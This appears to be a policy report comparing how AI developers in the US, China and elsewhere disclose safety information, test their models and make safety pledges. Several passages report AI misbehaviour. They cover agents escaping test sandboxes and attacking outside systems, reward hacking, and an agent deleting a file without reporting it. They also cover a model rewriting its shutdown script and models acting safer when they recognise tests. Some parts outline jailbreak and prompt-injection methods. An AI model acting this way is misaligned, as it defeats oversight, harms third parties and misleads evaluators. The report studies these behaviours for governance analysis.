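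Companies may also have run tests without publishing the results. The nine companies published results for 3.6% of their models, but they could have tested anywhere from 3.6% to 100% of them. The true share is probably well above the minimum, since Chinese regulators require safety assessments before a chatbot reaches the public, and companies file those without publishing them.

Publishing nothing is still a slightly bad sign, because a company with a good result has some reason to publish it. A silent company may have run no tests or disliked what it found. But this inference is weak where customers take little notice of safety results. A count of developers' disclosures also leaves out tests published by outsiders, such as the assessment of the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

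Competition may explain part of the gap at launch. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a commentary on Chinese developers, estimates that Z.ai normally releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months. On this account, Chinese developers work on raising their benchmark scores during the time American developers spend on testing. A company that releases a model within days of finishing it has little time to write a system card. In Interconnects' view, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is closer to the Chinese pattern, which suggests that a developer's competitive position matters as well as its country. However, these are an observer's guesses about private schedules, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety evaluation.

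Disclosure has increased since the count ended. MiniMax reported that its new M4 model could break out of an isolated test environment and attack the company's own systems, and it strengthened its defences as a result. DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risks, a kind of safety framework. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, describes both. One more model with results at launch would raise the share in the SemiAnalysis count only from 1.1% to 1.2%. A count of flagship models would show the change much sooner.

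### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies from several countries. It checked each company's flagship model against the same 100 yes-or-no indicators and gave one point for each adequate disclosure. Of the indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company responds to problems.

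Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* shows how strict the scoring is. Alibaba received the point for data size because its technical paper says it trained Qwen 3 on about 36 trillion tokens (small pieces of text). It received no point for data acquisition because the paper describes extracting text from PDFs and generating text with other models, but doesn't make clear where most of the material came from.

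Wan and colleagues contacted 23 developers. Seven prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two people separately scored every indicator and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then respond, and their responses raised the average score by almost 10 points.

Only ten of the 100 indicators deal directly with a model's risks and the measures against them. The table gives each company's total score and its points on those ten, calculated from the percentages Wan and colleagues published.

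| Developer | Total out of 100 | Risks and safeguards, out of 10 | Who prepared the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 9 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | 4 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 6 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | 7 | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | 3 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | 5 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | Researchers |
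| Mistral | 18 | 1 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | Researchers |

The total score is a poor guide to how much a company discloses about safety. OpenAI ranks seventh overall but ties for second on risks and safeguards, while Writer ranks second overall but sixth on risks and safeguards. The ten points are also a coarse measure, because each covers a different kind of information and a company gets as much credit for naming its risks as for publishing test results.

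Only four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI), or 31% of those Wan and colleagues studied, tested their flagship model's risks before release and published the results with it. This share is not directly comparable with the 1.1% of Chinese releases that had a result at launch, because Wan and colleagues looked at one flagship per company, while SemiAnalysis looked at everything its nine companies released.

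Google received no point for publishing risk results at release, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) lists Google DeepMind among the three of seven companies that reported substantial tests for dangerous capabilities. Timing can also explain this apparent conflict, because a company can publish substantial tests after releasing its model.

Companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. Preparing a report lets a company disclose things that no outsider could find. Companies that decline to prepare one may also be more secretive. On six indicators where any disclosure must already be public, such as whether the weights are available, the averages were much closer, at 4.6 and 3.5 points.

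The nine American companies averaged 43 and the two Chinese companies 29, but neither Chinese company prepared a report, which affects the comparison. The researchers also had to investigate three American companies themselves (Anthropic, Midjourney and xAI), and these averaged 25, slightly less than the Chinese companies.

### Sorting the scores by structure

The index can't be used to compare industrial structures, because all 13 companies belong to the competitive private market under the strict test in the first section. Wan and colleagues left out developers that aren't companies, and scored no state-directed champion and no team from Korea's national project. Any apparent comparison therefore depends on classifying some of these private companies under a different structure.

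Five of the 13 developers (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM, Midjourney and Writer) weren't sorted in the first section, and most of them don't compete to build the most capable general model. The next table shows the averages with and without them.

| How one sorts the companies | All 13: private average | The other 8: private average | Average of the reclassified companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private | 40.7 | 30.4 | none |
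| Mistral as a hybrid | 42.6 | 32.1 | 18 |
| Mistral and DeepSeek as hybrids | 43.5 | 32.2 | 25 |
| Alibaba and DeepSeek as state champions | 42.8 | 30.8 | 29 |

Reclassifying DeepSeek raises the hybrid average from 18 to 25, even though no company has published anything more. It would also be inaccurate, because scores and ownership need to come from the same date, and High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, still owned DeepSeek when Wan and colleagues scored it in 2025.

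The last row again rests on the mistake of treating Chinese companies as arms of the state. The supposed state champions trail private companies by 14 points when all 13 companies are included, but the gap is less than 2 points among the eight. Most of the apparent effect of state control therefore comes from including IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which have little to do with the race between frontier developers.

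Ownership explains little within the private market either. Alibaba is a large listed group and DeepSeek was a hedge fund's subsidiary, yet they received the same score on 88 of the 100 indicators. Among the six companies in all three editions of the index, Meta scored highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg controlled it throughout.

Disclosure has fallen at several companies with quite different owners. The average transparency score dropped from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Much of that drop could reflect stricter questions and a different set of companies, since only nine indicators stayed the same. But Wan and colleagues also found that some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. OpenAI, for example, named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues connect such changes with AI's shift from a research field to a commercial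 market. That explanation is consistent with the idea that competition encourages secrecy, but they didn't test it.

### Competition and secrecy

Companies cite competition as a reason for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said it kept the information private "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google argued that figures on computing power could reveal its methods to rivals and help attackers.

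These concerns apply more to information about how a company builds a model than to information about whether the model is dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for what goes into a model, but 7 of the 10 for risks and safeguards. Rivals learn much more from a description of training data than from a statement that a model failed to help with a biological weapon. So competition may reduce overall transparency but still allow a good deal of safety disclosure.

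Wan and colleagues point out that disclosing a model's risks could help harmed customers sue, while a high capability score helps sell the product. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results for their flagship model. Stronger liability could therefore make developers invest more in safety but publish less about it.

Five companies in the index belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and all five scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. These incentives would lead them all to disclose a moderate amount, even if they invest very different amounts in safety.

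### Customers, stock listings and language

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed much more than the rest. The four in the index (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers and 23 for the two that focus on consumers. A bank that builds a service on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and safeguards. But Amazon scored only 39, so having business customers doesn't guarantee openness.

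Companies with listed shares scored higher on average only because of IBM. The five listed companies averaged 46 and the eight unlisted ones averaged 37, but without IBM the listed average falls to 34. Listed companies must publish their accounts, but the accounts needn't mention safety, as those of Z.ai and MiniMax show. Before it listed, Z.ai didn't reply when Wan and colleagues invited it to take part. If its safety disclosures now improve more than those of unlisted Chinese rivals, that would be better evidence than these averages that listing increases disclosure.

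Company size probably matters too, because large companies can afford staff to write reports. The OECD (2025) analysed reports filed under a G7 code of conduct by companies including Anthropic, Fujitsu, Google, Microsoft, NTT and OpenAI. It found that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, especially in assessing risks to society. The companies chose whether to take part and described their own practices, so the reports can't show how typical those practices are.

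Any foreign count of Chinese companies' safety disclosures risks missing documents because of the language barrier. Wan and colleagues had a Chinese speaker search again for material on Alibaba and DeepSeek, but warned that their English searches may still have missed some. They also acknowledged that their indicators may reflect Western ideas of accountability, while Chinese companies may have other ways of working with their government.

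### Legal duties to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires some of this disclosure. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment, including how far outside evaluators were involved. They can remove trade secrets from these documents, and they report serious incidents to a state office, not to the public.

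The fine is at most $1 million for each violation. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the threat to a company's reputation probably matters more than the fine.

The European Union relies more on disclosure to regulators. According to Wan and colleagues, its AI Act requires little public information from model developers apart from a summary of training data. A code of practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act, only encourages companies to consider publishing the other documents they prepare. By late 2025, seven of the 13 companies had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were among those that hadn't signed.

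Companies that had signed at least part of the code scored 11 points higher on average than the rest, or 4 points higher excluding IBM. The code can't have caused much of this difference, because it appeared halfway through the scoring. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. Mistral, the only EU company in the index, signed in full but scored only 18.

The laws could eventually help separate the effects of regulation and ownership. California's main duties depend on a developer's computing power and revenue, regardless of who owns it. If disclosure rises at companies just above the revenue threshold but not at similar companies just below it, the law is a more likely cause than ownership. Analysts would need to compare the content of the documents as well as their number, because a company required to publish a summary can comply with a very short one.

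## Who tests the models, for what, and before or after release

A safety document is only as informative as the tests behind it. Two developers can publish equally long lists of results when one has spent months checking whether its model could help someone build a weapon and the other has checked for insults. Four questions tell them apart:

1. Which harms did the tests cover?
2. Who ran them?
3. When did they take place?
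4. Who could have stopped the release because of the result?

Developers usually test their own models. Third parties need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release, but afterwards anyone with access to the model can test it.

Testing a model only just before launch is too late to prevent some accidents, because a model can do damage before the public uses it. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from their offline environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents also hacked into companies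 from a supposedly secure internal environment.

Published documents often leave the fourth question open. Five American developers have expanded their safety frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. Without a numerical threshold, a developer can decide after seeing a bad result that it is acceptable.

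### American developers and two government institutes

The leading American developers do most of their testing in-house. Google DeepMind uses multiple-choice and open-ended questions to check whether a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). It also checks whether a model has reached an "alert threshold", an early warning that the model is approaching a dangerous level.

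Anthropic's system card for its November 2026 models covers biological threats, cyberattacks, influence campaigns and the ability to work without supervision. It also includes an assessment by METR, an independent evaluator (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's tests for scheming and for autonomous AI research were solid.

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the US government's testing institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute has since changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It also works with private testers. Its experts helped the data company Scale AI design a test of chemistry questions whose answers could be used for legitimate research or for an attack. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026)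 presents the test as the first benchmark from a research agreement signed in February 2025.

Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation. In September 2025 it received an early snapshot of an Anthropic model, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic says that outside evaluators use a connection that doesn't store their questions or the model's answers, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the test. The evaluators then share early findings so Anthropic can try to reproduce them. Early access gives testers more time, but the developer may keep training the model, so somebody has to check whether the findings still hold for the final version.

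The UK AI Security Institute tests for some dangers that customers would never notice. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that success rates in its tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute had not seen any model try to copy itself spontaneously. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents running on both companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation.

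Neither institute can block a release; the developer decides, and sometimes holds a model back. Anthropic kept its most powerful model from the public in early 2026 after finding that capable models could get around containment measures, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. The White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models in August 2026 but, as Hiscott and colleagues note, chose not to publish it, so outsiders can't see exactly what the American government wants tested.

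### The review that China requires

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration can refuse to clear a service. The rule does not cover research models or systems that a company uses only internally.

A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks that companies should check for, in five groups. The first group covers breaches of "core socialist values", which include undermining state power and national unity as well as promoting terrorism, violence or pornography. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine.

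The standard also requires acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of at least 1,000 questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones, so a company can't pass by blocking everything. A model could still pass with 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000. That may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but it would be a very loose limit for help with a biological weapon, which isn't the standard's main concern.

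In China, a body outside the company can stop a launch, but mostly over content that has little to do with catastrophic risk. The public can read the criteria but not the results. In the United States, CAISI has published some results, but the White House's framework remains confidential.

The industry ministry began building a separate benchmark in July 2026. According to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), a research centre under the ministry invited companies and experts to help design it. The benchmark has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the 2024 standard, so it probably builds on that list. It will use automated stress tests and human checks to look for false answers, data leaks and jailbreaks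 (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards). None of the six dimensions is specifically about weapons or loss of control, although value alignment might partly cover them.

### Frontier-risk tests in China

Other Chinese organisations do test for catastrophic risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-directed champion, builds its own models and tests those of other developers. It and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, wrote a framework that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can release a green model with routine monitoring. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and a developer with a red model must stop until it has reduced the risk.

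The laboratory's first round of tests, in 2025, covered Chinese and American models. None were in the red zone, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a second round, which covered five dangers: cyberattacks, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. This round added 17 complex hacking scenarios and found that recent reasoning models were much better at manipulation than earlier generations. It also found that corrupting 1 to 5% of a model's training data could make the model dishonest about unrelated subjects.

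Concordia AI also tracks how the risk from each model family changes over time. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the GPT and Claude families stayed at low risk in every area over a year. Cyberattack, biological and chemical risks from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models rose and then fell. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for Elon Musk's Grok, and biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan.

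In late November 2026 Concordia AI tested how a DeepSeek model responds to being shut down. The model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of runs without the provider's filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). About a week later DeepSeek published its risk policy, under which it tests models for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation and loss of control. The policy also separates the teams that test models from those that release them, and requires an ethics committee to approve open-weight releases in its higher risk tiers.

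Chinese developers test for frontier risks despite competition, but no regulator requires them to do so before they release weights. The state laboratory's results mostly come after release, when their only use is to warn users.

### Naver and G42

Public-private hybrids have published much less. Naver was one of the first five teams in Korea's national model project, and its 2024 safety framework covers loss of control and misuse. Naver aims to evaluate its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold. In a race, a fixed schedule keeps a developer from skipping a test just because a rival is about to launch. But Naver runs the tests itself and decides how to act on the results. Its framework also predates the national project, so it doesn't show what the government asks of the teams it supports.

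Abu Dhabi's G42, whose investors include a state fund and Microsoft, focuses on the risks of biological weapons and cyberattacks. Under its 2025 framework, G42 presumes that one of its models is below the danger threshold if it scores lower on relevant public tests than an outside model that is clearly below that threshold. For example, if another developer has thoroughly tested a model and found it safe, and that model scores 65 on a public biology test, a G42 model that scores 60 wouldn't need the full set of expensive tests.

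This is reasonable for a developer some way behind the leaders, but it works only if somebody else has done the testing and published enough of it. It could also miss a model with one specialised skill that the public test doesn't measure. A follower that spends little on testing may be relying on a leader's spending, so their testing budgets are hard to compare.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve such frameworks, including Naver's and G42's, and identifies shared elements such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights, safeguards on use and conditions for halting a release. The table below summarises how testing differs in practice.

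| Developer | Main harms tested | Who tests | When | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading American private developers | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy, deception | Developer, hired evaluators, US and UK institutes | Mostly before release | Developer |
| Chinese private developers | Political and illegal content by law; frontier risks at some firms | Developer and regulator; outside groups such as Concordia AI | Content before public launch; outside frontier tests often later | Regulator for public services; developer for open weights |
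| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Cyberattacks, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication | The laboratory | Mostly after release, on other developers' models | Government sponsors, for its own models |
| Naver | Loss of control, misuse | Naver | Every three months | Naver |
| G42 | Biological weapons, cyberattacks | G42, partly relying on others' results | Throughout development | G42's governance board |

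### Giving every developer the same test

Two outside comparisons, both launched on 1 December 2026, use tests that developers didn't choose. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security start-up Gray Swan, has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models, though not every model has been tested on every benchmark. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that developers can't train on them.

One of its tests measures reward hacking, or finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. Gray Swan gave 20 models 25 ordinary tasks in 11 settings and repeated each version five times. In one task, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with those Faisal reported.

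| Developer | Models | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Several, including Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot | Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |

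Every developer named in the table belongs to the private market, so the figures can't show how a state-directed champion or a hybrid would do. Results differ widely among private developers. OpenAI and SpaceXAI have the same government and many of the same rivals, yet their results are 50 points apart. Google's own models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a researcher who used one model to represent the company would reach a conclusion that depended heavily on which model they chose. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) notes that open-weight models were among the worst, but that the two lowest-ranked models were closed.

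Small gaps in the table mean little. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%, wide enough to change its rank. The ranking also depends on which harm is tested. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in a web page or file to take over an agent.

Gray Swan's tests of weapons safeguards measure how often a single attempt gets past them. The safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra failed 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones, while those on Google's Gemini 4 Neon failed 5.7% and 6.2% of the time. Google's failure rate for biological weapons was therefore about twice OpenAI's, a smaller gap than OpenAI's roughly tenfold lead on cheating.

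Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has some reason not to offend them.

The other launch, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), introduced a Safety Index covering 56 models. It combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals hold when users try common tricks. The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as weapons, cyberattacks and child abuse, and leaves out bias and other matters of judgment. Nvidia and Microsoft, which also develop models, helped write the list of risks that accompanies it.

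The Safety Index rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. If the score were an average that counted refusing harmful requests twice as much as answering harmless ones, a model that refused everything would get 67 out of 100, and one that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 95% of harmless ones would get 92. This balance matters when comparing markets, because a regulator that punishes bad answers could push developers towards refusing too much, while competition for customers could push them towards refusing too little.

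Chinese start-ups differ from one another about as much as American companies do. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, tested 15 open-weight models as agents in an offline environment. It gave them 735 dangerous requests, drawn from 180,000 real conversations, that involved hacking, fraud and invasions of privacy. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports that the models complied in about 15% of runs on average. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro complied in 8.4% and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%, though Moonshot and MiniMax are both private Chinese start-ups under the same regulator. The lowest rate, 3.6%, came from an American model, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small.

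Other comparisons place some of the same companies at the top and bottom. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to break. In XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, GPT-5.2 gave safe responses to 92% of prompts that combined text and images, while Grok 4.1 Fast and ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 scored far lower.

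OpenAI's models did well and Grok did badly in four separate sets of tests, by Gray Swan, Concordia AI, FAR.AI and XSafeAI. Both developers are private American companies, so the consistent gap suggests that something about the company itself matters a good deal, whatever the effect of the market. It could be the owner's priorities, the size of the safety team or the stage at which each company began investing in safeguards.

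### Why a good score can mislead

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. In June 2026, Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, measured how well models recognise tests, using a test developed by Anthropic that puts them in fictional situations that threaten their goals or continued operation. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 60%, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 17%. Chinese models had scored close to zero a few months before, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

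These differences could badly distort a ranking. Suppose three models all misbehave in 30% of situations they take to be real, but in only 5% of those they recognise as tests. A model that recognises 17% of tests would misbehave in about 26% of all tests, one that recognises 60% would misbehave in 15%, and one that recognises 80% would misbehave in 10%. The third model would look more than twice as safe as the first, although all three would behave identically in real use.

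The bias probably favours the most capable models. The Next Web reports that recognition has risen with capability, and that Neo Research attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning. The industrial structure that produces the strongest models will therefore tend to look safer than it is. China's mandatory review has the same weakness, since it is reliable only if a chatbot responds to the public as it did to the examiners.

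Testing each request only once also makes a model look safer than it would be against a persistent user. When Arena made each dangerous request five times, the average share of requests that succeeded at least once rose from 15% to 28.8%. For MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, it rose from 44.2% to 68.3%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that figure would have reached about 95%, so the model must refuse some requests fairly reliably and comply more readily with others.

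Test results also depend on the scoring method. In 29.5% of cases in Arena's test, the models took some action before finally refusing. An evaluator who read only the final answer would miss those actions.

The attacker's method can change results even more than the choice of model. The data company Dongbi and the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics put 313 high-risk science questions to 38 Chinese and foreign models for *全球大语言模型科技安全防范能力测评报告* (2026). Direct requests succeeded 7.6% of the time. When the testers disguised the purpose of a request and added examples, 53.8% succeeded. If two developers both report that their models refuse over 90% of dangerous requests, but one tested only direct requests, their models may differ greatly in safety.

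Open weights create another difficulty, because downloaded copies run without the developer's filters. Artificial Analysis therefore tests closed models through the developer's own service and open-weight models without safety classifiers. This is realistic, because a criminal would remove the filters. But it compares one company's whole system with another company's model alone, and many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

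Concordia AI's shutdown test of DeepSeek suggests how much the filters can matter. Under Artificial Analysis' rule, an open-weight model like DeepSeek's would get the worse figure, 40%, while an identical model available only through its developer's service would get 12%. The higher figure is the better guide to what a downloaded copy might do. An analyst judging how much a developer invested in safety needs both figures, because the filters cost money and the difference between the figures is roughly the filters' effect.

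## What developers have promised, and on what conditions

Since 2024, frontier developers have signed several joint pledges, and most of the leading ones have also written their own safety frameworks. How much a promise restrains a developer depends on what it requires, whether outsiders could detect a breach, what the developer would lose by breaking it, and whether it lets the developer do less when rivals do less.

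Suppose a company has promised to test a model for an extra month, which would lose it $20 million in sales. If it skips the tests, there is a 20% chance that outsiders find out, which would cost it $60 million in fines and lost customers. The expected cost of breaking the promise is therefore $12 million, so a company that cares only about profit would break it. If a rule made the company publish its test dates, the chance of discovery might rise to 50% and the expected cost to $30 million, and the company would keep the promise. But if the promise lapses whenever a rival skips its own tests, the company may be able to skip the extra month without breaking its promise.

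### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later. The signatories include the leading American developers, as well as Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI from China, G42 and TII from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from Korea, and Mistral from France.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those thresholds. This condition is strict, but each company sets its own thresholds and could set them high enough that it would never have to stop.

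Outsiders can easily see whether a company has published a framework. METR's comparison of twelve frameworks includes nine of the eleven American signatories but only three of the other nine (Cohere, G42 and Naver). The same government has some authority over both Abu Dhabi signatories, but the comparison includes only G42, not TII, which the state owns outright. Two companies are too few to support a conclusion about state ownership, particularly as Mistral and the three Chinese signatories, all privately controlled, are also missing from it.

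It is harder to see whether a company follows its framework, and the penalty for a breach is mostly bad publicity. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish a report on its safety tests until weeks later. That August, *Time* reported that 60 British politicians had signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about its testing. Google said it had kept its commitments. The Seoul text does not name a body that could settle the dispute.

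### The Chinese industry's pledges

Seventeen Chinese companies signed a separate pledge in December 2024, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Its six parts cover safety teams, model testing, data security, infrastructure, transparency and research. In the English list of signatories, DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu" and ByteDance through Volcano Engine, which it owns. Counting these, seven of the nine leading Chinese developers signed at the start, all except Moonshot and StepFun. China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom, both state-owned, signed the same text as the private companies.

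The signatories promised to have experts test models before every release or update, which is more specific than many Western pledges. They also promised to look for "uncontrolled" behaviour in AI agents and robots. But the text doesn't mention weapons, and it sets no thresholds, no deadlines and no result that would stop a release. For large models, it gives priority to general reasoning and to reliability in fields such as medicine, finance and law.

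The SemiAnalysis count, in which 94.9% of Chinese releases came with no safety disclosure, doesn't prove that companies broke this pledge, because the count starts in 2021 and the pledge doesn't require companies to publish test results. They promised to tell the public about potential risks "through model documentation, service agreements, or others", so a paragraph in the terms of service would probably be enough.

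A revised text, the Chinese commitments framework, followed at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. It added promises on frontier risks and international cooperation, which brought it closer to the Seoul commitments. Companies also reported what they had done to keep their promises. Such reports can show that a company has set up a safety team or built a testing tool. They are less useful for finding breaches, because a company is unlikely to disclose the tests it skipped.

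### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, requires developers to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, assess the model against that level, and send the EU's AI Office a report when they release it. They must also report serious incidents by set deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

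A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did, still has to meet the law's requirements another way. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue, compared with $1 million under California's law.

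The European rules apply to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, regardless of who owns the developer or where it is based. This makes them the closest thing to a common rule among these pledges, although they don't limit how fast anyone develops AI. The public sees little of what developers report, so outsiders have to rely on the AI Office to notice a breach.

### The White House accord

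On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text runs to two pages, including the signatures, and Trump posted it on Truth Social, his social network. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of controls:

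- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
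- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The part about unintended hacking follows the escapes from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic, and a similar incident at Meta.

The accord requires a company to have procedures but doesn't specify what result should stop a release. A company could set up all four layers, learn that its model is dangerous and release it anyway, as long as its board committee considered the problem addressed. Gan notes that companies don't have to publish the audit results. Outsiders might notice a missing board committee, since listed companies describe their committees in public filings, but they would probably never learn that an auditor had complained.

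The accord sets no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms similarly, and *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The signatories accepted that turning the four layers into law might later make sense. That would make the layers binding but still let each company choose its own speed. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying at the signing that "we can win safely", which still describes AI development as a race.

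Even a voluntary promise can carry some legal risk in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and shareholders can sue a listed company that misled them. Anthropic took on the risk of shareholder suits when it listed in November. Precise promises create more legal risk than vague ones, so a company's lawyers have a reason to keep its promises vague.

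| Pledge | Strictest requirement | Could outsiders see a breach? | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Don't develop or deploy a model whose risk stays above the company's own threshold | A missing framework, yes; an ignored threshold, rarely | Criticism |
| Chinese alliance, December 2024 | Test models before each release or update | Rarely | Criticism |
| Chinese framework, July 2025 | Earlier promises, plus work on frontier risks | Partly, through companies' own reports | Criticism |
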